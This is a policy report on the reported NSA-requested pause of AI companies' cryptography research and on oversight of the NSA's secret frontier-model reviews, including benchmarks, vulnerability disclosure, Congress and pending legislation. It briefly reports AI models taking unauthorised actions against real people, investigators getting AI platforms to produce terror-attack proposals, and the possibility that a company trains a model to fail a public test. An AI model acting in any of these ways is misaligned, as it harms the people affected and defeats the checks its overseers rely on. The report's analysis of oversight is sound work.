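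Defenders such as banks also need to know which encryption is weak so they can replace it, but anything that thousands of banks know will soon reach attackers. Officials removed whatever danger Fable 5 posed when they withdrew the product, but hiding a weakness in encryption doesn't remove it.

### From private warnings to a joint statement

VandeHei traces the dispute to the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

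The fullest account of the pause is *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report. Its unnamed sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's cryptography research stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the New York Times for a narrower request, in which the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

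The government first spoke publicly on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which can resist attacks by future quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) explained that these operators already faced a deadline of 1 January. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office also disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day.

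The assurance did not calm everyone, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. On 5 December the administration and the companies coordinated a response. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described it as an effort to quell fears about encryption. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly and restricted access to the findings. They also promised safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

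The two companies did not mention a pause, but they cited a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their use of this argument suggests that someone had asked them to slow down.

A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering further rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked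 for a pause. Officials could have stopped work on one subject and still believed they weren't slowing technology in general.

### Which encryption is at risk

When a customer visits a bank's website, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be watching. They then use that key with a faster cipher to scramble their messages. Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update came from its maker.

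These methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and seem very hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. RSA depends on that problem, and its main rival, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on a different one. Mathematicians have never proved that either problem is hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might break such assumptions, so the general danger was public well before the NSA's advice.

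A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has published post-quantum standards based on other mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect those standards. The standards replace only existing public-key methods, so the advice to adopt them suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods and not in the ciphers that encrypt the messages.

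Officials have not named the affected algorithm, and outsiders have tried to work out which one it is. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who knew some of the details and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues. The programmer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the problem may lie in a widely used size of elliptic curve. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken". The guidance was meant for defenders, but it also gave everyone else an idea of where to look for the problem.

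Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack beats its promised level of security, even if nobody could carry out the attack. Suppose a system should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break and someone finds a method that needs 2¹⁰⁰. The new method is about 268 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. These numbers are only an illustration, since the real ones are secret.

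On 30 November Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the leading post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say the private findings are unrelated to these papers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says the published attack would require a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions". NIST (2026) assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its standards, but Soghoian points out that NIST seems to have been discussing only the published papers. The assurance that the private findings leave the new standards intact therefore comes from the companies that made those findings, though the government's advice would make little sense if that assurance were false.

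### What the parties confirm

| Claim | Who makes it | Status on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Some encryption in use has newly found weaknesses | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government | Confirmed |
| The companies reported them to the government | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government | Confirmed, without dates |
| Enough computing power could plausibly let the companies break encryption | VandeHei, naming no sources | Unconfirmed |
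| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in several news reports | Neither confirmed nor specifically denied |
| Anthropic paused in October and Google in November | Unnamed sources in Geo News | Unconfirmed |
| The NSA may require clearances and a first look at findings | Unnamed sources in Geo News | Unconfirmed |
| The weaknesses are in elliptic curves | Outsiders' inferences and Schneier's unnamed source | Unconfirmed |

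British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, so the weaknesses are almost certainly real. The request to pause is very likely real too. Three news organisations reported it, though they may have shared sources, and Sam Altman came close to confirming it in a podcast on 6 December. Altman said the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine how this work is done and who sees the results. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Only one report describes the proposed rules, and they could easily change.

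### The NSA and the universities, 1977 to 1981

The NSA had a similar argument with American academics in the 1970s, when serious research on codes spread from governments to universities. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of this research. Meyer warned that publishing or presenting such work without a licence might break the law on arms exports.

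Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had acted on his own, but his letter still frightened people. Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend than students, so Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October. The government did not prosecute anyone.

In 1978 officials turned to secrecy orders. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. Inventors who disobey can face two years in prison. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order for an encryption device, and a group in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within months.

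Secrecy orders are still common, with about 6,000 in force in the early 2020s on all kinds of inventions. But the law covers only inventions in patent applications. It gives officials no power over a company that keeps an attack on encryption to itself or a researcher who posts one online.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, tried persuasion instead. In January 1979 he argued publicly that unrestricted publication could damage both the agency's interception of foreign messages and its protection of American ones, and he asked academics to help find a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up a study group that included scientists and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a committee with a majority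 from outside the agency would advise on disputes, but authors could still publish without making the changes.

According to the figures usually given, the NSA received about 200 papers in the scheme's early years and objected to nine, or fewer than one in twenty. Authors then revised six of the nine and withdrew three. These counts are approximate.

Davida was the study group's only dissenter. He thought that even voluntary review would discourage research that banks and businesses needed, and that the NSA should protect the country by staying ahead of everyone else. Later events mostly supported him, since open research produced much of the encryption that online banking now uses. There is little sign that the scheme itself did much damage, probably because it was so easy to ignore. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers that Xerox had sent it, but a copy reached the programmer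 John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

The case for secrecy is much stronger in 2026 than it was in 1981. Academics then mostly wanted to publish new ways of making codes, whereas the AI companies have found weaknesses in codes that billions of people use. But the reported pause stops the research, while the 1981 scheme let research continue and delayed only publication. The pause is also harder to refuse, because the NSA decides which of the companies' models count as covered frontier models.

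### What the courts decided about code

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government for requiring him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one, holding that the licence rule unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the government some room to regulate it because of what people can do with it.

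Courts would therefore probably strike down a law that required American mathematicians to get a licence before publishing, although a judge might still block publication of a working attack on every bank. Such an order may not last. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published much the same information.

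These rulings protect people who want to publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't want to publish their methods. Security clearances would also weaken the protection the rulings offer. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. Researchers who accept a clearance normally make a similar promise. If the NSA can persuade companies to require clearances, it may gain through contracts a power to review research before publication that it could not get by law.

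### The case for delay

Replacing encryption takes a long time because an organisation has to find every place it uses the old methods, including machines whose makers no longer update them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have some of the world's best engineers, aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and water companies will need longer. Publishing the code-breaking methods now would give attackers a head start on all of them.

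Messages that spies have already recorded are also a good reason to keep methods of breaking the old encryption secret, even after the new encryption is in place. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption can't protect a message that a foreign agency stored in 2024, so the only protection left is that the agency doesn't know how to read it.

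Both points concern publication. The main argument for also pausing the research is the risk of theft, because a spy can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October on suspicion of bugging a conference room makes that risk easy to believe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, observes that the effort spent on breaking encryption was tiny compared with that of building the models. Anyone who stole a model's weights could have the model repeat the work. The pause therefore protects much less if the weights are poorly guarded, and securing them better would reduce the risk whether or not the research continues.

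### The case against delay

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes coordination between companies, security agencies and researchers, and agrees that people need time to fix systems before the details of a weakness are published. But she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts mean less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a stake in the subject, but most of her argument is standard in her field.

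The argument about rediscovery is strong because a pause in America does not slow a rival working independently. How soon a rival might catch up is very uncertain. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guesses about a year. The American companies have not disclosed when they made their discoveries, so this report assumes they made them at the end of August 2026.

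| Assumed lag | Basis | When a rival could match the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Estimates cited by a source in Geo News | Late November 2026 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's gap between released models | Late December 2026 |
| 6–9 months | Carter | Late February to late May 2027 |
| 12 months | Mowshowitz | Late August 2027 |

Only the 12-month lag would give Anthropic and OpenAI until the end of June 2027 to finish moving their own systems. The table may be too pessimistic, since a rival also has to think of looking and devote computing power to the search. However, the NSA's announcement has already given rivals the idea. If a rival is only a few months behind, American researchers would do better to keep looking, so that they can warn people about what the rival will find next.

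Pausing also leaves knowledge unevenly spread. Cloudflare knows more than a small hospital, and its engineers can fix the worst problems first. Soghoian understands that the academics who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak. He worries that everyone else will panic and rush their upgrades, which could bring down important systems. According to one of Reuters' sources, some foreign cryptographers may lose access to their own work if the government classifies it.

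People outside the arrangement also cannot check the NSA's judgement, and the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian thinks NIST should speak for the government and that independent cryptographers should be free to discuss what they learn. He is right about NIST, whose job does not include reading foreign messages. Letting briefed cryptographers speak freely would be riskier, but a group of them could review the NSA's decisions in private and publish whether they agreed.

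### When a pause helps

A pause in publication helps when few groups can make the discovery, it stays secret, and the repair is under way. IBM's 1974 discovery met all three conditions, but the 2026 findings meet them only partly.

| Condition | IBM's technique, 1974 | AI companies' findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few groups can make the discovery | Only IBM and the NSA, as far as anyone knows | A few American companies, with Chinese developers perhaps months behind |
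| The secret holds | Until 1990 | The methods have not become public, but outsiders are guessing at the target |
| The repair is under way | IBM had already strengthened its cipher | The standards have been ready since 2024, but many organisations have yet to adopt them |

Even IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis did some harm, because designers who didn't know about the technique kept making ciphers that were weak against it, such as Japan's FEAL in 1987.

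The condition about rivals is the weakest in 2026, and it gets weaker every month. Mowshowitz thinks a pause might gain from a few months to a year or two, and Anthropic has reportedly used up two months already. Withholding the methods is easy to justify while organisations replace their encryption, but a complete halt to research is not. The small team that The New York Times described would be better, because fewer people could leak a discovery and the government would still find out what else was about to fail. NIST's cryptographers should be on that team. The pause on everyone else's research should have a published end date, which officials could extend only by explaining how far the repairs had got.

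## Holding the oversight agencies to account

The NSA now influences which AI models companies release and, if the reports on cryptography are right, what their researchers may study. People normally hold such a powerful agency to account by examining what it decided and why, but almost all of the NSA's decisions about AI models are secret. This secrecy also makes the agency's other weaknesses harder to see.

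### Rules that only some companies have read

The benchmark and threshold for covered frontier models are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework explaining how companies take part is not classified. The White House has chosen not to publish it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

Without seeing the rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike. In June it forced Fable 5 off the market but left GPT-5.5 on sale, although Anthropic's tests found that both models could identify the same flaws. A published standard would help people judge whether the government acted because of the model or because of its dispute with Anthropic.

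Large developers may also gain from the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Their advantage is small for now, because the framework doesn't cover open-weight models and few start-ups could afford to build a model that it does cover, but the advantage will grow as training gets cheaper.

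Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but gives the best defence of a classified benchmark: it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not to hide how long a review can last or how a company can object. In a coalition letter of 9 September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the signatories accept that the White House may need to withhold parts of the framework but ask it to release the rest.

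De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that under export law the government has long published thresholds for encryption, such as key length, while classifying its methods of assessment. Officials could follow this precedent for AI by announcing that any model able to complete a public test, such as UK AISI's 32-step network attack, will be reviewed. The secret benchmark would then decide the result of the review. A company might train its model to fail the public test, so the NSA would still need to be able to ask for models that don't pass it.

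De Mooy also wants yearly unclassified figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. There are so few developers that monthly counts of restricted models would soon reveal which company was involved, but yearly totals would mostly avoid this. Her proposal to let a model go ahead by default when the review period ends is riskier. Officials who found something dangerous on day 29 would need a legal way to hold the model, and no American statute clearly provides one.

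About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, according to De Mooy, and the government has not published how it chose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital, for example, could then check without hiring a lobbyist whether it qualified.

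*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies already face a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. Since the framework is unclassified, the usual national security exemption from freedom-of-information law shouldn't protect it. But a 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities, so people seeking the text may have more success requesting it from the Treasury or another department that helped write it.

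### Who checks the NSA's verdict?

The NSA helps build the benchmark and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models cross it. In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch errors. UK AISI's broken cyber task shows how easily errors happen. An error in a classified benchmark could let a dangerous model through or delay a harmless one.

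In the order's defence, the director has to consult three other officials, and the label imposes no legal duties. One decision-maker can also act quickly and take the blame for mistakes. But in August, Gao reported that the White House had not put any single department or official in charge of the framework as a whole. The National Cyber Director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were leading the work together, so a company with a complaint might not have known whom to ask.

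Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services.

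These centres would be independent of the companies but not of the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that such centres depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the other three. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the benchmark was poor, but it could still find broken tasks. An Energy Department laboratory could do the same work with more independence.

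Liu accepts that the extra step would take time. If the assessors needed two weeks after the NSA finished, a 30-day review would take 44 days. Having the assessors check the benchmark between reviews would be better because it wouldn't delay any model.

A civilian agency could make the decision instead, with the NSA advising it. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already disagreeing in May over who should evaluate models. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it would need a year or two to hire enough people. Its directors' short tenures and the June order to stop publishing assessments show that it isn't independent of the White House either. A law making CAISI the lead agency should give its director a fixed term and require the agency to publish its assessments.

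Chinese hackers read the commerce secretary's email in 2023, and the NSA lost control of some of its own hacking tools in 2016. Any worry about the Commerce Department's ability to keep secrets therefore applies to the NSA too.

### Judging models while collecting software flaws

The NSA breaks into foreign networks, sometimes by using software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. It also protects American systems, and for that purpose it would usually do better to report the flaw so that the maker can fix it. The government decides what to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017:

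1. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond.
3. If they disagree, they have about seven more business days to reach a consensus.
4. If they can't, the case goes to a board of ten departments and agencies, which normally meets monthly and can decide by majority vote.
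5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

The charter also allows exceptions, including for flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners.

The NSA secretly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years. It warned Microsoft after losing control of the tool it used to exploit the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same tool against computers without the fix and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. In its first public count, the US government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it didn't say how many it kept secret.

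AI will strain this process. A disputed flaw can take about two and a half weeks to reach the board and another month to get a decision, which is longer than a 30-day model review. A model that found a hundred serious flaws in a week would overwhelm a board that meets monthly.

A bigger gap is that the process covers flaws but not the models that find them. The NSA has an interest in slowing a model like Mythos, because defenders could use it to find and repair the flaws the agency relies on. But it also has an interest in staying friendly with the developer. DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report from August that the NSA was testing Mythos on American military defences and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Because these interests conflict, outsiders can't assume that the agency is too strict or too lenient and correct for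 it.

The NSA's defenders can fairly argue that people who break into networks are the best judges of whether a model can do the same. In December the agency also urged operators to replace vulnerable encryption, even though it might have been able to read more foreign messages if it had said nothing. There is no public evidence that the NSA has ever delayed a model to protect its own operations, but such evidence would almost certainly be secret.

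The White House could reduce the conflict by extending the equities process to model tests. If a model found a software flaw during government testing, the government would tell the software's maker unless the board voted to keep the flaw secret. The NSA's director could also record whether the agency was using, or wanted to use, the model under review.

The NSA's inspector general already has clearance and could check those records by auditing a sample of decisions afterwards, without delaying any release. But the defence secretary can block an audit on national security grounds, provided he tells Congress. President Trump also fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

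Watchdogs can do some testing themselves. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that government investigators got all four of the most-used AI platforms to produce proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings.

### What testers owe the companies

Government testers rely on developers for models, and sometimes for computing power and their next job. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power to CAISI for joint research, and it reportedly withheld a model from UK AISI in September. A tester who expects to need a developer's help again might soften a report about that developer.

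There is little sign so far that pressure from companies has damaged official testing, and political pressure has done more visible damage. In July UK AISI published an embarrassing account of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions against real people. CAISI has published much less, but because the White House stopped it, not the companies. Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish as much as possible, partly because its reports warn American businesses about security problems in Chinese models.

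Testers can't avoid some dependence on developers, because only developers have the unreleased models and their engineers know how to run them. It is easier to stop depending on developers' computers, because the government could readily afford enough of its own for testing. If testers accept gifts, they should publish the amounts. A compulsory fee on developers would be safer than a gift, because a company couldn't withdraw it after a bad test result.

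### What Congress has asked, and what it can see

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent six senior officials nine questions about restrictions on AI models. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked how a company can rebut a finding, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how officials record the changes they tell developers to make to a model. Good records would cover even informal requests, like the one to OpenAI in June.

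The senators argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and say that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. That is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but a hospital choosing a supplier would reasonably care whether its model might suddenly become unavailable.

The deadline passed in early September, and there is no public sign of an answer. Democrats were still pressing for one a month later, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

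Republicans have asked questions too. Senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury about federal oversight of models that companies haven't released (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Senator Todd Young requested formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, September 2026).

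In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested several questions for Congress, including whether testing should stay voluntary and how the shutdown of Anthropic's models will affect other companies' willingness to take part. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws. It is also unclear which agencies should do the technical work.

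Members of the House and Senate intelligence committees can see much more than other members of Congress. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Members and cleared staff can read secret reports and question the NSA's director, and the committees help set the agency's budget. Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test suggests that the director tells senior members about AI.

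But rating an American company's product is not clearly an intelligence activity, and the other departments involved answer to different committees, so there may be no single committee that sees the whole process. Warner, the Senate committee's vice-chairman, signed the August letter, so either he didn't have the answers or he wanted them made public. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Congress could add both through the intelligence bill it passes in most years.

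### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, who would have to take public comments on proposed rules before finalizing them.

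The bill's heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Three-year thresholds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor and send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The same, plus continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

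The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would very probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

A compliance auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, while a verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. That closes the main gap in Illinois's law. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first. But developers would choose their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. To address this, the bill provides that a verifier can lose its licence if it approves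 models that turn out to be inadequately protected.

Two details of the bill need fixing. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though efficiency gains will let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The bill also has the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary and doesn't mention a Senate vote.

The bill would make companies much more accountable than the agencies that oversee them. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Starting in 2028, the under secretary would report to Congress each year on company incidents, but not on the government's own decisions to restrict models. Public rules would still give outsiders a standard to compare those decisions against.

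LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law cleared the House Science Committee in June. The AI Incident Reporting Act would do more for Congress itself because, as De Mooy explains, it would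 make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after a report of a serious incident.

### What each remedy would cost

The proposals give few timetables, so most of the times below are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Time to set up | Delay to each model | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly unclassified summary | Weeks | None | Readers may work out which model officials restricted |
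| Published criteria for trusted partners | A few months | None | Attackers learn what kinds of organisation hold powerful models |
| Audits by an inspector general | Months | None | Small, because the auditors already have clearance |
| Assessment by research centres | Months | None if they check only the benchmark; perhaps two weeks if they check each result | More people see the secret tests |
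| Civilian lead agency | One to two years | None once it has enough staff | A second agency has to protect models and secret tests |
| Licensed private verifiers | About two years under the FRONTIER Act | None, because they work continuously | Private staff and subcontractors see company secrets |

The summary and the partner criteria should come first, because the president could order both without Congress and neither would reveal a test question. Inspector-general audits should come next. A civilian lead agency would do the most to separate evaluating models from spying, but it would need a law and a larger budget. Private verifiers are worth having as a check on companies, though they would do little to hold the NSA to account.

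### Britain and the European Union

| | NSA's designations | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Executive order | No statute of its own | AI Act |
| Publication | Neither results nor framework | Many results and methods | Guidance and a code of practice; few enforcement decisions so far |
| Appeal | None in the order | Little to appeal, since it can't restrict a model | A hearing, then the EU courts |
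| Scrutiny by legislators | Mostly secret | Public questions from House of Commons committees | Public questions from the European Parliament |

Britain separates two jobs that the NSA combines. GCHQ has its own process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, while UK AISI tests the models and publishes results. But UK AISI publishes because ministers let it, and they could stop it as quickly as the White House stopped CAISI. Parliament's oversight of the institute is also fairly weak, as the institute's two-month delay in answering a Commons committee showed. A statute requiring the institute to publish its results would protect the best part of its work.

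The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis. Before the European Commission can fine a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The office has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it has little record to judge. European appeals can be slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and a court annulled most of that decision in 2022. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a slow appeal ended. EU judges can suspend a decision during an appeal, but they rarely do.

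American courts can move faster. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic within weeks. An NSA designation would be harder to challenge, because the label imposes no legal duty and the company may never see the evidence. Congress could fix that by entitling developers to a written explanation and, within days, a hearing before a judge cleared to read the classified part.
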